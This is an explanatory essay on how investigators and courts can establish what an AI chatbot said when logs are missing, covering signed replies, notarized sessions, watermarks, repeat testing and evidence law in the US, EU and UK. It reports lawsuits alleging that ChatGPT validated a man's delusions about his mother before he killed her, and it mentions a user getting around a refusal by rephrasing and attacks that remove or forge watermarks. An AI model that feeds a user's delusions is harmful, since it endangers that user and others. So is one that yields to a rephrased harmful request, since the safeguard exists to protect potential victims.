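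Network checks cover what power meters miss. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for existing data centers in which auditors rerun recorded work on site. MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, treats guards, access controls and wiring inspections as prerequisites. A reader asked Naci, who posted the design online, how inspectors would know that data leaving one data center was not going to unmonitored computers elsewhere. The reader suggested monitoring every authorized site and matching the hash of whatever leaves one with the hash of whatever arrives at another. That would not find undeclared sites, which inspectors would have to look for through chip sales, electricity use or people who work there.

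These checks could expose a hidden service with thousands of users, but they couldn't reveal that one conversation was missing. By Solberg's figures, an ordinary run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model takes one chip about two seconds, far too little for a data center's power meter to detect.

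## What can be established without the developer's help

A conversation missing from the developer's log may still be on the user's phone. People who oppose storing logs for a long time can point to such copies, and to tests that anyone can run, as evidence that investigators don't always need the developer's records. How useful these sources are depends on who has a copy, whether others can trust it, and what the investigators want to know.

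### Copies that users keep

A user can save a chat as a screenshot, a share link or an exported file. Screenshots are the weakest evidence, because a user can rewrite the text on a page in the browser before capturing it. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose verifiable chat transcripts in *VCT*, point out that users can also edit exported text without leaving a trace. Share links often lead to a page that the developer can change.

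A phone seized by police is better evidence because examiners copy its storage and hash the copy, which lets the defense check that nobody altered the copy afterward. But a chat app may keep only recent conversations on the phone and fetch the rest from the developer. The phone also contains no filter scores or reviewers' notes.

Under the GDPR, users in the EU can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. This right covers more than chats, so a user could ask whether the developer had flagged the account. However, the developer runs the search, and the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died.

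### Relatives' access and the Connecticut case

Many families do not realize that they can get a dead relative's chat logs, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page on which the law firm Edelson PC seeks clients. Often they need only the relative's phone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them in a lawsuit. The family's copy forced OpenAI to respond with evidence of its own. The company said the quotations were selective and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

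Relatives who don't have the phone depend on the law. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform act that lets an executor request a dead person's digital files. The executor generally needs the person's prior consent to see the contents of emails and similar messages, but not to see other files. It is not settled whether chatbot conversations require this consent. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding could help heirs, because the uniform act takes its definition of an electronic communication from related federal law.

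The uniform act helps the user's heirs, but the victim may be someone else. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months and posted some of the conversations on social media. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Its complaint relies on the posted chats, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother's printer was a surveillance device and built on his belief that she had tried to poison him.

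Soelberg chose which chats to post, and Fortune (2025) reported that they include no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. He may never have raised the subject with ChatGPT, or he may not have posted those exchanges. The full chat logs would probably settle which. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reported that the estate alleges OpenAI refuses to provide them. According to the complaint, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason, Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025) reported. In its public response, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings and was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress, but it did not address the logs.

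Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court later that month. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* quotes replies that the estate's lawyers reviewed, including a mock medical report that put his "Delusion Risk Score" near zero. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss or pause this suit in April 2026 because the case over Adams's death might not resolve the questions about her son's death.

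The suit over Adams's death has moved more slowly. In February, a judge grouped it with other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). No public report shows that her estate has since received the full history.

### Replies that the developer signs

A developer could give users much stronger evidence by signing each reply. Its server would hash the request, the reply, the time and the model's name, and sign the hash with a secret key. If the courthouse attacker had saved the novel scene with its signature, police could check it against the developer's public key without asking the developer for anything.

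Email already works in a similar way. Many email providers sign outgoing messages to fight spam, and reporters have used the signatures to authenticate leaked emails, including some from Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The main privacy objection to signed chats is that a blackmailer who steals one can likewise prove it is real. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green urged Google to publish its old signing keys regularly. Anyone could then forge the signature on an old email, so it would no longer prove that a stolen email was real.

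If a developer signs each reply separately, a user can show a refusal and hide the answer that came next. Xing and colleagues, cited in Du and Chen's paper on blame among AI agents, address this by linking all the exchanges in an account. Each question-and-answer pair includes a hash of the previous pair. If the user edits an old question or asks for a new answer, the software starts a new branch and keeps the old one. It combines the branches into one root hash for each conversation, then combines those into one root hash for the account. The user's device and the developer's server both sign the account's root hash.

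If the courthouse attacker deleted the chat that contained the scene, the software would replace it in the account's tree with an entry that records the deletion and commits to the original contents. Investigators could tell that a conversation had existed but could not read it. His devices also compare the signed roots they receive, which would expose a developer that showed his phone one history and his laptop another.

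The extra work is small. In tests of a prototype by Xing and colleagues, the main operations took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and the security data increased the size of a 21-kilobyte text by 0.9 percent.

The design also lets users share signed excerpts, and the recipient can verify that nobody changed them. However, an excerpt containing only the refusal would pass the same check. A user could also tell the chatbot to write something incriminating, then share the result without the instruction. A careful recipient would ask for the whole conversation and proof that it belongs to the signed account.

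All of this requires the developer to take part. No large chatbot company is known to sign the text replies it sends users, and most have an obvious reason not to, because signed replies would give every user evidence to use against the company. But signing would also give companies some protection from forged screenshots.

### Notarized web sessions

A user can also get evidence from a developer that refuses to sign anything. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, assures the user that a reply came from the developer's server. The user can't prove this to anyone else, because the browser and the server share the same secret keys, so the user could have invented the reply.

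As a toy example, suppose the server protects each message with a tag, which is the message's number multiplied by a secret key, 7. Message 12 gets the tag 84. The user's browser also knows the key, so the user could invent message 13 and give it a valid tag, 91.

Now suppose the user holds only 3 and an independent notary holds 4. The user can calculate 3 × 13 = 39 but needs the notary's 4 × 13 = 52 to reach 91, and so cannot forge the tag alone. In this example, anyone can find the key by dividing 84 by 12, but real tags are harder to reverse.

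Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, explain how one such system works:

1. The user's computer and the notary set up the connection together, each with part of the secret keys. The website doesn't have to change anything or give permission.
2. The user's software commits to the data it received. The notary signs that commitment and the server's identity without reading the chat.
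3. The user shows chosen parts to a verifier, such as a court's expert, who checks them against the signed commitment.

In the other main design, the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the website. *DECO* (2019) introduced a system that also lets users prove a statement about the data while keeping the data secret. In principle, a user could prove that a chat contains a certain sentence without revealing the rest.

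Few people would notarize a chat while having it, but they can do so later. Opening an old chat makes the server send it again, so a relative with access to the account could notarize its whole history the morning after an attack. The relative could then prove it if the developer later deleted or changed a chat, but if the developer had already changed one, the notary would only confirm the altered version.

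The notary must also be independent of the user, because the two together hold the complete keys and could forge any conversation. A court would have more reason to trust a notary it appointed than one chosen by a plaintiff.

### Watermarks and stored fingerprints

The victim of an abusive image usually has the image but no access to the account that produced it. Several developers, including OpenAI, attach signed information about an image's origin to the file. A screenshot does not keep that information, and many social networks remove it on upload.

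A watermark is harder to lose, because the software works it into the content itself. In a method for text that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into a green group and a red group, then slightly favors the green ones. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. If the groups are equal in size, about half the tokens in ordinary text are green. For a text with *n* tokens, of which *g* are green, the detector calculates

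*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2).

Suppose the courthouse scene has 800 tokens and the watermark has made 480 of them green. Then *z* is 80 divided by 14.1, or about 5.7. Ordinary text would score that high roughly once in 100 million tries. A 15-token refusal with the same share of green tokens would have nine, and ordinary text of that length has nine or more about 30 percent of the time. Watermarks are therefore almost useless for proving that a system gave a short refusal.

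Text watermarks are also easy to damage. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed one for ChatGPT but was still deciding whether to release it, partly because people could defeat it by having another model reword the text. Google watermarks text and images from its models with SynthID.

Image detectors make mistakes too. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that its detector for DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time, recognized about 98 percent of that model's images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of images that no AI had made. If a regulator ran a detector with those error rates on 20,000 images, of which 200 came from the model and the rest were not made by AI, the detector would correctly flag about 196 images and wrongly flag up to 99, so about a third of the matches could be wrong. OpenAI's detector also flagged 5 to 10 percent of images from other companies' models, which makes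 it a poor way to decide which of two developers is responsible.

Some people will try to remove or fake a watermark. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo described a tool that reduced detection to 43 percent or less for the image watermarks they tested. A team at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker could spend under $50 to learn enough about a text watermark to forge or remove it, with an average success rate of more than 80 percent. A forged watermark could make text from another source look like the output of a developer's model.

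A developer could instead store a fingerprint of everything its system produces and search for matches. The fingerprint is designed to still match after small changes, such as resizing an image or rewording a sentence, whereas an ordinary hash would not. In a 2023 experiment with 15 million stored texts, researchers recognized 80 to 97 percent of reworded outputs while wrongly matching 1 percent of human writing. That error rate is too high for a match to be the only evidence against anyone, but the developer could check a match by comparing the texts.

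The developer usually controls the detector and the stored fingerprints, so if it tells a victim that her image has no match, that is another self-report. A California law that takes effect in August 2026 requires large providers to offer free detection tools for images, video and audio. Public tools make victims less dependent on the developer's account, but an abuser can also use them to keep altering an image until the detector misses it. Giving the detector's key to an independent laboratory would avoid some of that risk. Even then, a match would normally identify the system but not the person who used it.

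### Testing the system afterward

Investigators with an ordinary account can ask the chatbot the courthouse question again. One harmful answer would show that the safeguards can fail, as one did with Grok, but repeated refusals are much weaker evidence.

Suppose investigators ask 300 times and the chatbot refuses every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and each try is independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

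*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If users sent ten million such requests, a rate of 1 percent would mean 100,000 harmful outputs. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Harmful outputs at that rate in ten million requests |
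|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | 10 |

A developer would probably ban an account that kept asking how to attack a courthouse long before it reached three million requests. The table also applies only if the tests resemble what users ask. Repeating one wording 300 times reveals little about how the system responds to other wordings. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, got her campus scenario by rephrasing a request that ChatGPT had just refused.

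The system may also have changed since the incident. Soelberg used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months after his mother's estate sued. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT's memory of his earlier conversations deepened his delusions. An investigator with a new account would test a different model, without the months of conversation that may have shaped ChatGPT's replies to Soelberg.

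A chatbot's answers vary randomly, so it is hard to draw conclusions about one person's chat from tests. If the chatbot gives a usable answer in 10 of 100 tests, its true rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent, but this does not show whether the man got one. Du and Chen face a similar limit when they rerun agents' actions to find what caused an accident. If the model is on a developer's servers, they repeat the run many times and report a range of likely effects and a score for how closely the new actions match the recorded ones.

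Regular testing before an incident would help investigators account for changes to the model. If a university had asked the chatbot the same set of dangerous questions every week and published a hash of the results, investigators could look up how it behaved in the week of the man's request. They would still have only a rate, but for the version he used.

### Claims that remain out of reach

Outsiders have the best chance of checking a claim that the system produced a particular output, because a signature, a notarized session or a watermark can sometimes link a surviving copy to the developer. They can also verify a refusal if the user kept a signed or notarized record of the whole conversation, but someone who has just carried out an attack is unlikely to have kept one.

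Outsiders can establish almost nothing about the system's refusals to other users. Researchers could ask thousands of volunteers to donate their exported chats, but people who have asked for help with an attack are the least likely to volunteer. For the same reason, outsiders cannot confirm that safeguards catch 99 percent of dangerous requests, even if they test many prompts of their own.

Outsiders have even more trouble checking what the company knew. The police can say whether and when the company called them, and a user in the EU might learn that the company had flagged his account. Otherwise, outsiders mostly depend on employees who are willing to talk. The chats Soelberg posted show what ChatGPT told him about his mother, but not whether anyone at OpenAI read those messages before she died.

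## Who should bear the cost of missing records

OpenAI may hold the only evidence of whether Soelberg ever talked to ChatGPT about killing his mother. If those chats were gone, a jury would still have to decide her estate's lawsuit. In most civil cases the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, so a gap in the evidence usually hurts the claimant. Legal rules can change this by setting what courts presume when a record is missing, withheld or disputed. Those presumptions affect whether a developer gains from keeping good records.

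### Lost evidence in US federal courts

US federal courts deal with lost electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule, reproduced in *Rule 37(e) Today* (2016), applies when a party should have kept data for an actual or expected lawsuit, lost it by not taking reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm.

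The judge can go further only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the lost data would have hurt that party, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In extreme cases, the judge can decide the lawsuit against that party.

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a party had been careless in losing records. Allman (2020) notes that the current rule requires intent, which is stricter than the "culpable state of mind" those courts required. In *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc.*, a judge in the US District Court for the District of Maryland wrote that even gross negligence is not enough.

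Judges usually have to infer intent from behavior. National Law Review's *Rule 37 in Action* (2025) discusses *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group*, in which an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a waitress's harassment suit because she had deleted text messages with coworkers. The court looked at when she deleted messages and which ones she kept. A developer's software deletes chats on a schedule, whatever they contain, so its deletions give few such clues about intent.

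Suppose a family's lawyer writes to a developer ten days after a user's death, but the developer doesn't stop the automatic deletion of the user's chats on day 30. The developer has broken its duty to preserve them, but only through carelessness, so the judge can't tell the jury to presume that the chats would have hurt the developer's case. The judge can let the family explain how the chats were lost, or bar the developer from claiming that they contained a refusal. If the software had erased the chats a week before the death, the family would get nothing under the rule, which one court said "does not create a new duty to preserve evidence."

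Rule 37(e) therefore encourages developers to delete records before a lawsuit looks likely and to be careful with them after that. The rule doesn't apply in state courts, where Adams's estate is suing. In California a jury may draw its own conclusions from willful suppression of evidence, but state law generally protects companies from sanctions for routine deletion in good faith.

### When a missing log is evidence

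The focus on intent makes some sense, because a missing record is evidence of wrongdoing only if developers with something to hide are more likely than others to have lost it.

Suppose that in 100 disputes over what a chatbot told someone, the chatbot encouraged harm in 40 and refused in 60. If developers lose the log in 60 percent of the harmful cases and 20 percent of the refusals, logs are missing in 24 harmful cases and 12 refusals. A missing log then raises the chance that the chatbot encouraged harm from 40 percent to 67 percent, which is enough for a claimant to win. But if every developer deletes every log after 30 days, the chance stays at 40 percent, because the deletion has nothing to do with what the log contained.

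People who want a tougher rule argue instead that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A developer can save a chat for almost nothing, while the user's family may not know it exists. But the committee that wrote the 2015 rule worried that companies afraid of sanctions would spend heavily on keeping far too much. When a chatbot developer keeps too much, its other users also lose privacy.

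### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon strengthen a European claimant's position against a developer that refuses to produce a log. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It covers software, including AI, and both psychological harm and physical injury. The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date that a recent correction moved forward by one day.

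A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, in which case an unreadable database file would not satisfy the order. Reed Smith also warns that many EU countries do not treat communications with a company's own lawyers as privileged. A court might therefore be able to order disclosure of those lawyers' advice about whether to call the police.

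If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant doesn't have to prove why the manufacturer withheld it, although the manufacturer can still try to show that the product wasn't defective. The claimant must also connect the defect to the harm. The court presumes that link if the defect typically causes that kind of harm, but a developer could argue that a suicide has many possible causes.

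The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A developer that has deleted a log, or never kept one, is not withholding it, so the presumption encourages developers to hand over the records they have but doesn't encourage them to keep records. The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have let courts presume fault if a company disobeyed an order to preserve evidence.

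A claimant without the log has one other option under the new directive. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. Developers may argue that a missing chat is a gap in the facts, not a matter of complexity. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the directive.

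Developers will probably also argue that a chatbot's reply is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A family could answer that it is suing over the software's safeguards, which a newspaper doesn't have. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

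Most EU countries were late in putting the directive into national law. Reed Smith reported the following position with less than four months to go before the deadline of December 9:

| Progress | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Germany, Italy, the Netherlands |
| First steps | 7 | France, Ireland, Austria |
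| No known public progress | 5 | Spain, Portugal, Greece |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming to pass their laws in the fall. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If a country misses the deadline, a family there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't add a presumption to that law.

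Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule. A large enough update can bring a chatbot under the new rules, so lawyers may have to argue about which version the user was using, and they would need the developer's records to settle it.

### The presumption behind the Horizon prosecutions

In English criminal cases, the law favors whoever produces a computer record. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In principle, a defendant needs only a little evidence of a fault to make the prosecution prove that the record is reliable, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*.

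Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required prosecutors to prove in every case that the computer had been operating properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on replacing that requirement with a presumption that the computer had worked properly. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office responded to the consultation. The Post Office prosecuted its own staff and branch managers, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that it argued for the change. The change took effect in 2000, when prosecutions based on Horizon, the Post Office's new accounting system, were beginning.

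Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Parliament overturned convictions in bulk in May 2024.

People disagree about how much the presumption contributed. A blog post copied in GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The UK government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* argues that restoring section 69 would not solve the problem.

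Disclosure was clearly a large part of it. But the presumption could matter without anyone quoting it, because it spared the Post Office from having to prove that Horizon worked. The subpostmasters needed evidence of faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built the system, held most of it. A family disputing a chatbot's log would be in much the same position.

Horizon also shows the limits of tamper-evident records. Fujitsu employees stated in court that digital seals protected the stored data from alteration. Even with working seals, the accounts could still be wrong if a fault had corrupted the figures before the system stored them. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

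In March 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Their amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the judge was satisfied that it was reliable. In the debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that France, Germany and India all require more proof of reliability than England. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make a case without access to the system. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it because the government preferred to change court procedure.

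The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those procedures, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making parties prove in every case that a computer worked (*Minutes*, 2026). This concern is reasonable because almost every prosecution now involves phone records or messages. In May the committee approved narrower changes on hearsay from computers, for ministers to discuss with the peers. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not change the hearsay rules, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

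The presumption that computer systems are reliable has a less certain role in civil cases. Mayer Brown says that no equivalent presumption replaced the old civil rule, but Marshall (2020) writes in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* that the subpostmasters' own civil suit showed how hard the presumption is to overcome. Wherever it applies, a company has little reason to test its records or document faults in them, because a list of known faults is what an opponent needs to rebut the presumption.

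### One death under three rules

In another hypothetical case, a young man dies by suicide, and his family says a chatbot encouraged him. The provider says the chatbot refused to discuss the subject and gave him a crisis line number. The family has no copy of the chat, but he texted a friend that night that the chatbot had agreed with him. The court admits the text message as evidence.

A court could apply one of three rules:

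- **Claimant proves.** The family must show that the chatbot probably encouraged him.
- **Missing record counts against the provider.** If the log is unavailable, the court presumes that it would have supported the family, unless the provider proves otherwise.
- **Verifiable record required.** The court ignores the provider's claim of a refusal unless outsiders can check the log behind it. The family can use ordinary evidence but still has to prove its case.

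| | Complete log | Deleted log | Log never kept, for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant proves | Whoever the log supports | Probably the provider | Probably the provider |
| Missing record counts against the provider | Whoever the log supports | Family | Family, unless the law excuses lawful deletion |
| Verifiable record required | Whoever the log supports, if it can be verified | Probably the family, because nothing answers the text | Probably the family, for the same reason |

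US federal law is close to the table's top row unless the family can prove intent. The EU's directive would help the family if the provider had the log and refused to produce it, a case the table doesn't include.

The rules also affect whether providers have reason to keep their logs. Suppose ten families sue over similar deaths, and in three of the cases the chatbot encouraged the user. Only one of those three families has the whole chat on a phone. If claimants must prove their cases, the provider loses three suits if it keeps its logs and one if it deletes them. If missing records count against the provider, it still loses three if it keeps the logs, but it could lose all ten if it deletes them.

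That is a strong reason to keep records. But a provider that deleted its logs would also have to pay seven families whose relatives the chatbot had not encouraged. Many people would accept that result if the provider had deleted the logs to hide something, but it is harder to defend if the deletion kept a promise of privacy to users.

Requiring a verifiable record can be unfair even when the log is complete. A provider with an honest but ordinary log could lose because it has no receipt from an independent service. If the court applied the same standard to both sides, it would have to ignore the text to the friend as well. The family would then lose whenever the provider had no verifiable log, so the rule could reward providers for not building one.

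### Giving credit only to verifiable records

Supporters of such a requirement say that developers will not adopt tamper-evident logs until courts give them a reason to. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, similarly argues that software developers and prosecutors should have to prove that a system is reliable.

Small developers could find the requirement expensive. The cryptography costs little, but the developer has to protect the signing keys, pay an independent service and show a court that every chat goes through the log. Those costs are much the same for a company with five employees as for one with five thousand. Many small companies also rent their model from a larger developer, so perhaps neither company has the full record.

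The larger developer could issue receipts for its customers' chats as part of the service. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as California does from its incident-reporting fines, but basing the exemption on revenue would be a mistake. Character.AI was a startup when a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of its chatbots died in 2024. The number of users, their ages and what they use the product for would be better guides to how much evidence to demand.

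Openly released models raise a different problem because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer never sees the chats. If a missing log counted against the developer, it could lose a case about a conversation it had no way to record, even if someone else had altered that copy of the model to remove the refusals. Few companies would release a model openly under that rule.

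The obvious reply is to put the burden on whoever ran the model. If a company offered the model through its own app, that company could have kept a log. If the man ran the model on his laptop, any record would be there, and the family would be better placed than the developer to produce it. The EU's directive makes a similar distinction: it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects.

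This leaves victims of someone who ran the model privately with little recourse, since the killer may have wiped the laptop and there is no company to sue. Strict rules for commercial services could also push dangerous users toward private copies. That is a reason to keep those rules modest, though most people will keep using commercial services because they are convenient.

Services that lawfully keep no records have the best objection to a court holding a missing log against them. That ruling would in effect order them to store everyone's chats, even though privacy law requires companies to keep no more data than they need. Hospitals and law firms that chose such a service for good reasons would lose it.

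Supporters can answer that if the service signs its replies, the only verifiable copy can stay on the user's device. The family in the example could then find the chat on the user's phone. If he had wiped the phone, the provider would still have no defense, although it had done nothing wrong.

A court could avoid punishing providers in that position by treating a missing log as neutral if the provider had published its deletion schedule before the death and applied it to every user. By the calculation above, the missing log would then not be evidence of what the chat contained. The provider would also have to show that it kept no other copy. A company that deletes chats for privacy but keeps copies to train its next model should not get this neutral treatment.
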